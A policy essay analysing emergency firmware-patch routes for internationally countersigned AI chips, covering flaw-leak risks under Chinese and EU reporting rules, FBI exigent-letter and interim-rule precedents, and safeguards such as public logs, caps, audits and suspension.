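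Microsoft has suspected leaks at least three times. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) describes the first two. In 2012, Microsoft accused Hangzhou DPtech Technologies, a Chinese security company, of breaking its agreement by disclosing information about a major Windows flaw. Microsoft expelled the company, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. In 2021, Microsoft suspected at least two other Chinese partners of leaking flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign, which it blamed on Hafnium, a Chinese espionage group.

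The third case, in July 2025, involved SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Attackers broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, and Beijing denied involvement. Kaohoon International's *Microsoft Limits Chinese Access to Early Alert for Cybersecurity Breach* dates the first signs of exploitation to 7 July, shortly after Microsoft told its partners about the flaws.

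That timing is suspicious but does little to prove a leak. Partners normally get details about two weeks before the monthly patch day, which fell on 8 July, so they would have had them since about 24 June. But an attacker who found a flaw independently during those two weeks would have produced the same timing. According to OODA Loop's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws*, it was unclear how the attackers had discovered the flaws, though Microsoft had investigated whether a partner leaked them.

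Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft limited access to the programme that same month for partners in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which would include China. The programme's members include about a dozen Chinese companies, which used to receive proof-of-concept code showing how to exploit a flaw. Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here* explains that they now get a general written description instead, at the same time as the patch.

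An oversight body couldn't easily copy Microsoft's test, which restricts companies whose governments would learn of the flaws, because the countersigners are themselves governments. Microsoft also doesn't need a partner's consent to release its patches, so it can cut off a partner without delaying them. The chip patches would need countersignatures, and a state has little reason to sign a patch it can't see.

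### China's reporting rules

Some signers may learn of a flaw without help from the oversight body. China's rules on reporting flaws took effect on 1 September 2021, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that companies doing business in China must report flaws in their own products, or in products they use, to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, whether or not anyone is exploiting them.

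The industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners can see reports sent to the industry ministry. One partner is a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Cary told The Record that the American equivalent would be to make companies report flaws to CISA and have the CIA and NSA work with it on the database.

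It is harder to show that Chinese hackers use flaws reported under these rules. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Cary and Del Rosso trace how reports could reach the ministry's hackers. They also cite Microsoft's view that Chinese groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws was a "likely" result of the rules, but caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. These sources are all American. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use, so Chinese officials would have similar suspicions about American signers.

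The rules also bar people from giving information about a flaw to overseas organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer, according to Vumetric's *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021). If a Chinese cloud company found a flaw in an Nvidia chip, it could tell Nvidia and would have to tell the ministry, but it apparently couldn't tell a foreign oversight body. If Huawei found a flaw in its own chip, showing the fix to foreign countersigners might break Chinese law. An agreement that included China would probably need an explicit exception to this rule.

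Companies have reason to take the rules seriously. In late 2021, a researcher at Alibaba found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source program, and told the foundation that maintains it. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, China's industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

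### The EU's reporting rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, confirmed three days later that the reporting platform was running. The act's text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets three deadlines:

1. Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw, the manufacturer sends an early warning.
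2. Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any protective measures.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report with a fuller description, the details of the fix and anything it knows about the attackers.

The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The CSIRT then passes them to its counterparts in the other member states where the product is sold. The reporting duty covers hardware as well as software, so it seems to include accelerators sold in Europe. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that it covers products the manufacturer no longer supports.

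The EU duty to report exploited flaws doesn't cover the flaws that matter most to an agreement on AI chips. Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act* defines an exploited flaw as one that a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. If an owner uses a flaw to get around the limits on its own chips, no one has acted without the owner's permission, so the manufacturer wouldn't have to report the flaw.

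| | China | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws | All that a company discovers | Those that attackers are known to be using |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a description |
| Who gets the report | Industry ministry | National CSIRT and ENISA |
| Who else sees it | Police ministry, CNCERT/CC and its partners | CSIRTs in states where the product is on sale |

Suppose a chipmaker that sells in the EU and China learns of an exploited flaw on Monday morning and needs five days to write a fix. It has to warn the EU by Tuesday, report to the Chinese ministry by Wednesday and send the EU a description by Thursday. The fix is ready on Saturday. If the chipmaker tells the countersigners only then, some of their governments will have known about the flaw three days before the others. States that want equal treatment should therefore start the clock when the chipmaker makes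 its first legally required report.

### When governments may hold a report back

Even EU members don't always tell each other everything immediately. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) lists when a CSIRT may delay passing a report on. One case is when the manufacturer expects to have a fix within 72 hours, though the CSIRT must share the report if the fix doesn't arrive in time. Another is when the report contains enough information to build an attack. If part of a report is enough for the others to protect themselves, the CSIRT can also share that part and send the rest once a fix is out.

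ENISA can also receive a reduced version of the report in rare cases, for example if sharing the details would harm a member state's essential interests. It then learns only that a report exists, which product it concerns, the general nature of the attack and that someone has raised security grounds for withholding the rest. If ENISA sees a risk to the whole EU market, it can recommend that the CSIRT share the full report, but the act doesn't let it demand this.

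An oversight body could use rules like the EU's for early warnings. But the EU's system works with partial information because nobody has to approve the manufacturer's fix. Countersigners have to decide whether to let new code run, and a general description of the flaw isn't enough to judge whether that code is safe.

A collection of unfixed flaws is also worth stealing. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), published on cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Cyber Resilience Act, calls the EU's register an extraordinary target. An oversight body would hold fewer reports but possibly more dangerous ones, since it would also have the source code of the fixes. If its systems were compromised, it would need another way to send patches to signers. The EU's rules let CSIRTs stop using the shared platform if it is compromised.

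### Does the patch give the flaw away anyway?

One argument for showing signers everything is that the flaw stops being secret once the chipmaker releases the patch, because attackers can then compare the old firmware with the new. On this view, signers learn of the flaw only a few days before everyone else can.

There is some support for this. *2025年中网络安全漏洞威胁态势研究报告* (2025), a report by the Chinese security company QiAnXin, found that the time from disclosure of a flaw to a working attack had fallen to a record low. The European Commission's regulation also mentions that attackers may find a flaw easy to exploit if the vulnerable version differs only slightly from earlier, safe ones. But neither source is specifically about chip firmware.

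A dishonest signer who learns of the flaw at the start of the review has a head start over outsiders. It lasts for the length of the review plus the time outsiders need to work out the flaw from the released file. If outsiders need one day, the head start is 3 days with a 2-day review and 31 days with a 30-day review. The case for sharing everything with signers is therefore much stronger when the review is short.

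The argument is also stronger for small patches. A fast track that allows only the fix itself makes patches easier to review, but it also makes the flaw easier for attackers to find, because they know that every changed line matters. A fix is harder to spot in a release like Nvidia's September driver, which fixed 98 flaws at once.

If the chipmaker encrypts its firmware so that only the chips can read it, outsiders may learn very little from the release. The signers would then know far more than everyone else, perhaps for years, and the argument would mostly fail. Encryption also makes it harder for owners to check what they are running, so the states might not want to encourage it.

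A flaw that attackers are already using may still be known to few people. One intelligence service may have used it against a few targets, in which case telling five states could add four more that know how to use it.

Finally, the argument assumes that knowledge of a flaw soon loses its value because owners install the patch. Owners may not install it if the flaw helps them. Releasing the patch reveals the flaw to every owner, but signers see it earlier, which gives their states time to set aside some chips that can still load the flawed version before anyone expects those chips to be patched.

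### Reviews that reveal less

The chipmaker could send all signers the source code, the patch and an explanation at the same moment. Every signer could then review the patch fully, and none would get a head start. But this wouldn't protect chip owners from a signer that leaks or misuses the flaw, and that risk grows with the number of signers. If each state independently has a 5% chance of leaking or misusing a given flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two states and 23% with five. The chipmaker could word the explanation slightly differently for each state, so that a leaked copy would reveal its source, but that wouldn't catch a state that used the flaw without leaking the document.

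Another option is to let reviewers read the code only on isolated machines in a secure building, as Huawei did in Banbury. They could take nothing out except their decision to sign or refuse. This protects the source code well but doesn't keep the flaw secret, because a reviewer can memorise a two-line fix. The reviewers could stay in the building without phones until the patch is released, which might be tolerable for a 2-day review but hardly for a 30-day one.

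Isolation weakens the review, because reviewers can't ask specialists at home for help or use tools that nobody installed beforehand. Their governments would also have to accept a yes or no from a few people without an explanation. If one state's reviewers refused, the others couldn't find out why without learning about the code.

Instead of doing a full review, signers could check only how the chipmaker built the file and which parts it changed, though their signatures would then vouch for less. A sealed machine could rebuild the old and new releases from source, confirm that they match the shipped files, and list the components that differ. The signers would check that the protected parts hadn't changed. They might learn, for example, that the fix was in the memory manager, which would help an attacker narrow the search for the flaw but wouldn't reveal it.

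The signers would then not know what the new code does. They would approve an update with a backdoor in the memory manager, or one with a bug that accidentally stopped the unchanged rule-enforcing code from working. The design would make more sense on chips that isolate their components better than Nvidia's do today.

The chipmaker could also give a general description before signing and a full explanation after installation, which is roughly how the EU's staged reports work. The signers couldn't do any check that requires the code until chips were already running the patch. Their signature would therefore have to be provisional, with an end date like the one for vendor-only signing.

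It is hard to decide when installation is over. The final report the EU requires is due 14 days after the fix becomes available. If owners install a patch at a steady rate over 20 days, 70% of chips would have it by then, but if they take 43 days, only a third would. The states could wait until, for example, 95% of chips report the new version, but a chipmaker with something to hide would then benefit from slow owners. A final deadline for the explanation would prevent the chipmaker from delaying it indefinitely.

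### Matching the review to the flaw

The best design depends on the flaw. If attackers are already using a flaw that hurts owners, simultaneous disclosure and a 2-day review seem best, since much of the secrecy is gone and each day of delay leaves owners exposed. If the chipmaker found the flaw itself and sees no sign of attacks, there is less hurry and more secrecy to protect, so a few reviewers on isolated machines would be better.

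Flaws in the code that enforces the rules are the hardest to handle. The signers need to read every changed line, so checking only the build or waiting for a later explanation isn't enough. But every state that learns of the flaw can use it to cheat. Isolated review is probably the least bad choice, combined with a promise from each state to update its chips within days of signing and to let the chips report their stored minimum version.

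The signers also need a rule for a state they suspect of leaking. The European Commission's regulation lets a CSIRT withhold reports from another CSIRT that has had a security breach, or that seems unable to keep secrets, until that CSIRT has dealt with the problem. On a governed chip, withholding reports would make the quorum harder to reach, because the excluded state couldn't be expected to sign. If there are five signers and each meets the deadline 90% of the time, excluding one lowers the chance of getting three signatures in time from 99% to 95%, and of getting four from 92% to 66%. If every approver must sign, excluding one would block the patch.

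## How can an emergency route be misused?

An emergency route can be misused in ways other than a signer leaking a flaw. A chipmaker that can release a patch in two days instead of 30, or with no countersignature, has a good reason to call more of its releases urgent. Its home government may see the route as a quick way to get new code onto foreign chips. Signers, however, may be tempted to delay approval, because they can demand something in return for a patch that other states badly need.

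### Placeholder letters at the FBI

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI's New York office needed phone records quickly, so a phone company placed an analyst there who could look them up on the spot. At first the analyst released records only in return for a grand jury subpoena, a formal legal demand that prosecutors working in the same offices could supply quickly. The US Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, reports that after the prosecutors moved out, the analyst began in November 2002 to accept "exigent letters", which claimed an emergency and promised a subpoena later. The agent who signed the first letter saw it as a placeholder, and the New York office did serve the promised subpoenas.

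Some of the New York staff then helped to set up a new analysis unit at headquarters and brought the practice of sending these letters with them. *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (2010) reports that the unit sent at least 722 letters between March 2003 and November 2006, or about one every two days, asking for records on more than 2,000 phone numbers. Many of the letters involved no emergency, and in most cases nobody had sought the subpoena that the letter mentioned. Some staff stopped using letters and asked for records by email or on post-it notes.

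The unit had little reason to use the ordinary route. It had no authority to sign national security letters, the FBI's usual legal demand for such records, and an agent in a field office needed four approvals for one. An exigent letter needed no approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. The emergency route seems to have become the normal one without anyone deciding that it should. When investigators asked staff why they had signed exigent letters, some said they had inherited the practice, and others said they thought somebody else had approved it.

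The FBI sometimes claimed emergencies that didn't exist to get phone records, and it made some of its requests on Post-it notes. A note like that wouldn't work on a governed chip, which checks a signature every time, but the chip can't check whether there is an emergency.

### Calling a release urgent

A chipmaker could gradually overuse the emergency route without lying. If an ordinary review takes 30 days, every manager with a late fix has a reason to request the faster one, and how often they get it depends on the definition of "urgent." All four of Nvidia's GPU driver bulletins between October 2025 and September 2026 listed flaws with CVE numbers, so a rule that required only a CVE number would have let Nvidia treat each release as an emergency. If reviewers had taken the full 14 days of vendor-only signing each time, a chip would have spent 56 days of the year running code that only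 Nvidia had approved. Under a rule that required evidence of attacks, probably none of the four would have qualified.

American rule-making is one source of numbers on how often officials use an exception when they decide for themselves whether it applies. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and collect comments before it takes effect, but they can skip this step if they find "good cause", such as an emergency. When an agency issues an interim final rule, it collects comments after the rule takes effect. This is much like vendor-only signing followed by ratification.

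GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, covers rules from January 2013 to January 2025. An earlier report of the same name, GAO's *Federal Rulemaking*, covers 1997, and GAO (2012) covers 2003 to 2010. Their figures for major rules, those with large economic effects, are:

| Period | Major rules | Issued without prior notice |
|---|---|---|
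| 1997 | 61 | 11 (18%) |
| 2003–2010 | 568 | about 35% |
| January 2013–January 2025 | 1,177 | at least 128 (11%) |

These figures don't show a trend, because the latest report counts only interim rules and a similar type used for uncontroversial changes. The yearly figures within that report are comparable, though. Agencies issued 45 of its 128 rules in 2020 and 24 in 2021, compared with two to ten in each year outside the pandemic. The number fell once the pandemic eased, so heavy use of an emergency route doesn't have to become routine.

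People may use an emergency route for minor changes that aren't urgent. In 1997, U.S. agencies skipped prior notice for about half of their 4,658 final actions, mostly for what appeared to be administrative or technical matters. People seem to use exceptions when the ordinary procedure is too burdensome for the task. An oversight body could make this less likely by giving trivial releases their own quick route, so that nobody has to call them emergencies.

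A government can also encourage the use of an exception without changing the law. In April 2025, the US president issued a memorandum telling agencies to repeal certain regulations without asking for public comment wherever the good-cause exception allowed it. GAO considers it too early to know the long-term effect.

### Extra changes and endless renewals

An emergency patch for a real flaw can also include changes that aren't urgent. Nvidia's September 2026 bulletin listed one critical flaw and 113 others, and a chipmaker might put all the fixes into one urgent release because they were ready. Reviewers would then have two days to check all of them, along with any other changes a dishonest company had added.

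The FBI letters had the same weakness. *Review of the FBI Use of Exigent Letters* (2010) found that only 77 of the 722 letters, or 11%, gave a date range for the records. As a result, the FBI received records for longer periods than a proper request would have covered, including some unrelated to the investigation. A similar limit for chips would be a rule that an emergency release may differ from the last approved version only by the fix. Nvidia can work this way, since its November hotfix for the runaway log file added one fix to the previous driver. The drawback is more releases, and so more interruptions for owners.

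Temporary approvals tend to last when nobody has to end them. Agencies never issued a final rule for 64 (55%) of the 116 interim rules in GAO's latest report. Thirty of the 116 set up pandemic loans for small businesses, and some of those may have had no final rule because they were no longer needed. But an interim rule stays in force without a final one, so an agency that is happy with the interim rule gains little by finalizing it. Agencies also explained their rules less during the pandemic, when only 33% of interim rules included information on costs and benefits, compared with 93% of those issued before or after the public health emergency.

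The single countdown described earlier would stop a chipmaker from renewing its own permission. The weak point is that a majority of signers can extend a release by 30 days at a time. Refusing an extension reopens a security hole, while granting one has no immediate downside for a signer, so signers with a backlog could easily grant twelve in a row.

Officials could also clear a backlog of unratified patches by approving them all at once. In 2006, after the inspector general started asking questions, the FBI issued 11 "blanket" letters to cover records that it already had. Eight of them covered more than 1,500 phone numbers. The law didn't allow retroactive letters, and none of the 11 mentioned that the FBI already held the records, in some cases for more than three years. If each ratification names a single file by its fingerprint, one signature can't cover several releases, but tired officials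 could still rush through ten ratifications in an afternoon.

### A stolen emergency key

The emergency route makes it worthwhile to steal a signing key from the chipmaker. If every update needs countersignatures, a thief who has only the chipmaker's ordinary key can't get a file accepted. The emergency key, however, works without countersignatures for a limited time. It also has to be available at any hour, so it is harder to guard than a key that staff take out of a vault once a quarter.

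The limits on emergency releases matter more after the key is stolen than in normal use. A chipmaker that abuses the key risks losing it for a year, but that penalty doesn't deter a thief, who is restrained only by the protected parts and the end date. The states can cancel the stolen key, but the cancellation takes effect on a chip only when the chip receives it, and isolated sites would receive it last.

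Splitting the key among three of the chipmaker's employees, and requiring any two of them to sign together, would make theft harder and need not add more than about an hour to a release. Even so, the chipmaker may keep quiet about a theft and hope that nobody uses the key, because admitting it would be embarrassing and would leave the company without an emergency route. The agreement could require a report within a day and promise a replacement key in return.

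### Pressure from the home government

A chipmaker's own government can pressure the company, so it doesn't need to steal the key. Nvidia's location tool is a recent example of how fast a company's position can change. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes the tool before its release as an optional update for customers. About a year later, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the Commerce Department would use it for audits.

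Congress hadn't yet passed the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to track their chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) placed it in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in November. But Nvidia had other reasons to please Washington. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* notes that Huang was due to face three House committees the next day. He had briefly lost his job over a scandal that month. Trump backed his return, and the board said senior officials in Washington saw no national security risk in it.

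The tool isn't a backdoor, because customers know about it and it can't switch a chip off, and smuggling is a fair reason to want it. A foreign government would worry about how quickly political pressure turned an option into a condition. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a claim by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, that Nvidia's representatives told him in private that they could meet its tracking requirements. An industry association to which Nvidia belongs had called those requirements potentially unworkable. Foster concedes that Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. He plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting.

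Companies can also gradually start cooperating in this way without an order. Employees of three phone companies worked inside the FBI's analysis unit until January 2008, and FBI staff regarded them as part of the team. The phone company employees sometimes wrote the exigent letters and gave them to FBI staff to sign.

A government that wanted, for example, to add a location lock to chips in one region might turn to an emergency release because it would need the cooperation of only one company. If the release also needs signatures from on-call officers of two rival states, the company can truthfully say that it cannot do this alone, an excuse that a chipmaker selling abroad might welcome.

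### The argument about kill switches

China already suspects American chips of containing hidden controls. In mid-2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip made for Chinese data centres to comply with US export limits. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documents about an alleged backdoor that could serve as a remote kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* describes the concern as "tracking and positioning", and notes that American lawmakers were then proposing location checks for exported chips.

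*No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which Nvidia published in English and Chinese, denies that Nvidia's chips contain any of these and argues that no government should require them. Nvidia argues that a built-in control that can disable a GPU is a permanent flaw that hackers would eventually find, and that it would destroy foreign trust in American technology. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip with a backdoor for the government, which the US National Security Agency promoted. Researchers found basic flaws in it. Nvidia accepts optional software that users control, such as a tool for finding a lost phone, because users know about it and consent to it.

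Supporters of governed chips had tried to answer this objection before Nvidia raised it. In his February 2025 talk, Dalrymple proposed that owners should be able to trust the hardware never to spy on them or alter their data, whatever firmware it later received. Governments could stop certain computations, but only under disclosed policies, and they would have no secret way to shut down a data centre. The signers could also permanently give up the power to make certain kinds of rule.

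Aarne and Petrie add protections against the governments themselves. A chip's user would always know what the chip was being asked to prove to an inspector, and could refuse. If the chips needed operating licences, a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so all those states would have to agree before anyone's chips could be disabled. If the states couldn't trust a common design, two rival blocs could each build their own guarantee processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors disagreed.

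This last design would stop a backdoor in one processor from working alone, but it would make emergency patches harder. If a fix changed what one processor allowed, the other would need a matching fix at the same time, and a bloc could lock the other bloc's chips by delaying its half.

Nvidia's case is strongest against a secret control held by one party, which none of these designs includes. Disclosure doesn't answer all of Nvidia's case, since the Clipper Chip was a public programme and still had flaws. Any mechanism that can stop a chip from working adds code that may contain mistakes, and the emergency route adds more. But Nvidia's post doesn't discuss the company's own power to sign firmware for every GPU it makes, which is already a single point of control. Countersigning would take some of that power away, and vendor-only signing in an emergency would give it back for two weeks at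 a time. For a Chinese buyer, the emergency route is therefore the part of the agreement that most resembles the alleged backdoor.

### Holding back a signature

A signer who refuses to approve a patch can do as much damage as a chipmaker who rushes one. Firmware expires under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, so one approver could refuse to sign its replacement until the others made concessions. Aarne and Petrie describe this as holding the whole system hostage. They acknowledge a possible argument for it, that a group of states could use the threat to demand a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. This argument is much weaker for a security patch, because the delay hurts chip owners who have no part in the dispute.

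A state that refuses to sign a patch also gains leverage each day, because the damage from the unpatched flaw grows. It could demand a concession unrelated to AI safety. In November 2026, the US Senate's defence bill contained three measures to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. If American data centres had needed a Chinese signature on an urgent patch that month, Beijing could have asked Washington to drop those measures in return. Washington could likewise demand concessions before signing a patch for Chinese chips.

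Each side could refuse to countersign the other's patches, and this shared power might restrain them both. If Chinese data centres run Huawei's chips and American ones run Nvidia's, refusing a signature does the refuser no immediate harm. But both companies will need signatures again within months, so each side can block the other's next patch. That could keep both of them cooperative, or a single quarrel could leave both sides' chips unpatched. No international body has ever countersigned chip firmware, so there is no record of which is more likely.

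States could escape a hostage-taker by extending the old firmware, but this also allows the secret extensions described earlier. The number of signatures needed for an extension determines which abuse is easier. Suppose there are three approvers. If one signature is enough, any state can secretly extend its old firmware, but nobody can force a lockdown. If all three must sign, any state can force a lockdown by refusing, and none can extend its firmware alone. If two must sign, either abuse takes two states working together.

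As with the secret extension, the chipmaker could sign an emergency release for a few favoured data centres without telling the other states. Aarne and Petrie's idea of keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs could also apply to the emergency key. If the other states had seen emergency releases 7 and 9, they would know to ask about number 8. However, the numbering wouldn't reveal a secret release until the other states saw a later one, and it wouldn't constrain a thief who had copied the key out of the device.

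Deliberate refusal is also hard to prove, because an honest but slow state would give the same excuse, that its experts need more time.

### Public logs

One safeguard is a public log of every signed update, with its fingerprint, the date, the signers and the reason. The chip could require a receipt from the log before running an update, so that nobody could use one without logging it.

A log would have exposed the scale of the FBI's practice early. The inspector general's office identified 798 letters but believes there were more. It couldn't determine the total because the FBI kept poor records. One agent estimated that he had signed at least 50 to 60 letters, but investigators could find only 19 of them. Knowing about the letters wasn't enough to stop them, however. FBI lawyers learned of the practice in late 2004 and later approved its continued use with a revised letter. Similarly, US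 agencies publish their interim rules in full, which allowed GAO to count them, but more than half never led to a final rule.

Logs would probably work better against theft and secret releases. If thieves had to log a file before any chip would run it, the chipmaker could spot the unfamiliar entry within hours. A special release for one country would stand out too, as long as that country's ally or rival didn't run the log. But whoever issues the receipts proving that files were logged could block a patch by refusing a receipt or being offline. It would help to have several logs in different countries and let chips accept a receipt from any of them. The log entry could leave out the reason for a patch until owners had had time to install it.

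A log would also show which states hadn't signed. Suppose an honest state misses the deadline one time in ten, and there are 12 releases a year. The chance that it misses four or more by accident is about 3%, so the other states could reasonably confront a signer with that record. But if a state signs eleven patches promptly and withholds its signature from the twelfth because its hackers are using the flaw it fixes, its record would look the same as that of an honest state that missed one deadline.

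### A yearly cap

The states could limit each chipmaker to, say, four emergency releases a year. At the FBI unit's average pace, a limit of 12 letters a year would have run out in about three weeks, and someone would have had to explain why. But it would also have blocked urgent requests, and some of the letters did concern urgent investigations.

A yearly cap would have caused the same trouble for these fast rules. If Congress had set it at ten, the highest number in any year outside the pandemic, agencies would have had to drop 35 of the 45 they issued in 2020. Such a cap has no effect in quiet years but closes the emergency route in the year when people need it most. Chip security could easily have such a year, since the number of driver flaws Nvidia reported rose about sevenfold between two consecutive bulletins in 2026.

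A cap of four emergency releases a year also encourages the chipmaker to put as many fixes as possible into each one, which is what reviewers least want. A hostile signer could exploit the cap by refusing ordinary approvals until the chipmaker has used up its emergency releases, then demanding something in return for approving the next patch.

A softer cap avoids the worst of this by letting the chipmaker keep using the emergency route after the fourth release, but only with the signatures of two on-call officers. No cap protects against a home government that wants one special release, because the first use would be enough.

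### Audits afterwards

A compulsory audit has the best record of any safeguard here, because the inspector general's review ended the FBI's practice. After the review's first report in March 2007, the FBI stopped using the letters, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out of its offices. It also deleted records for nearly 20% of the phone numbers in the exigent and blanket letters. But headquarters had issued its first letter in March 2003, so the practice had gone on there for four years by then. The inspector general judged the FBI's own earlier attempts to fix the problem seriously deficient.

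Each emergency release should automatically trigger an audit, and the chipmaker's own government shouldn't run it alone. Auditors with a few weeks can go through every difference between two versions, so they should catch unrelated changes fairly reliably. They would also catch a false claim of urgency if the agreement defined urgency clearly. American courts have struggled with this kind of definition, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* describes confusion about what counts as good cause. The auditors also need the authority to judge whether a claim was justified, which GAO didn't do when it counted how often agencies cited the exception.

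Refusals to countersign should be audited too. Once owners have installed a patch, an independent team could test the technical objection a state raised against it. A state whose objections repeatedly proved baseless would find it harder to use such objections again. The audit would come too late to help owners whose chips stayed vulnerable in the meantime.

### Automatic suspension

Under the last safeguard, a chipmaker would lose the emergency route if a release wasn't ratified by its deadline. If the phone companies had similarly refused new letters from the FBI until the promised subpoenas arrived, the practice at FBI headquarters would probably have ended in its first months. Chips are well suited to enforcing this rule because they can't develop loyalty to the chipmaker, as phone company staff could to the FBI.

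The same safeguard would have been too blunt for rule-making. If agencies had lost the right to issue interim rules whenever they failed to finalise one, many would have lost it over the 64 unfinished rules, some of which may no longer have been needed. For the same reason, a chipmaker should be able to close a release by replacing or withdrawing it.

Suspension also gives a hostile signer a way to block emergency releases. If ratification needs every signature, one state can withhold its own until the deadline passes, and the chipmaker loses the route meant to get around such a refusal. One answer is to suspend the chipmaker only when a majority of signers reject a release, and to extend the deadline when signers don't respond. But a chipmaker whose government has a friendly majority among the signers would then never face suspension. The states could avoid this by leaving the decision to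 the auditors, provided the chipmaker's rivals and allies can agree on whom to appoint.
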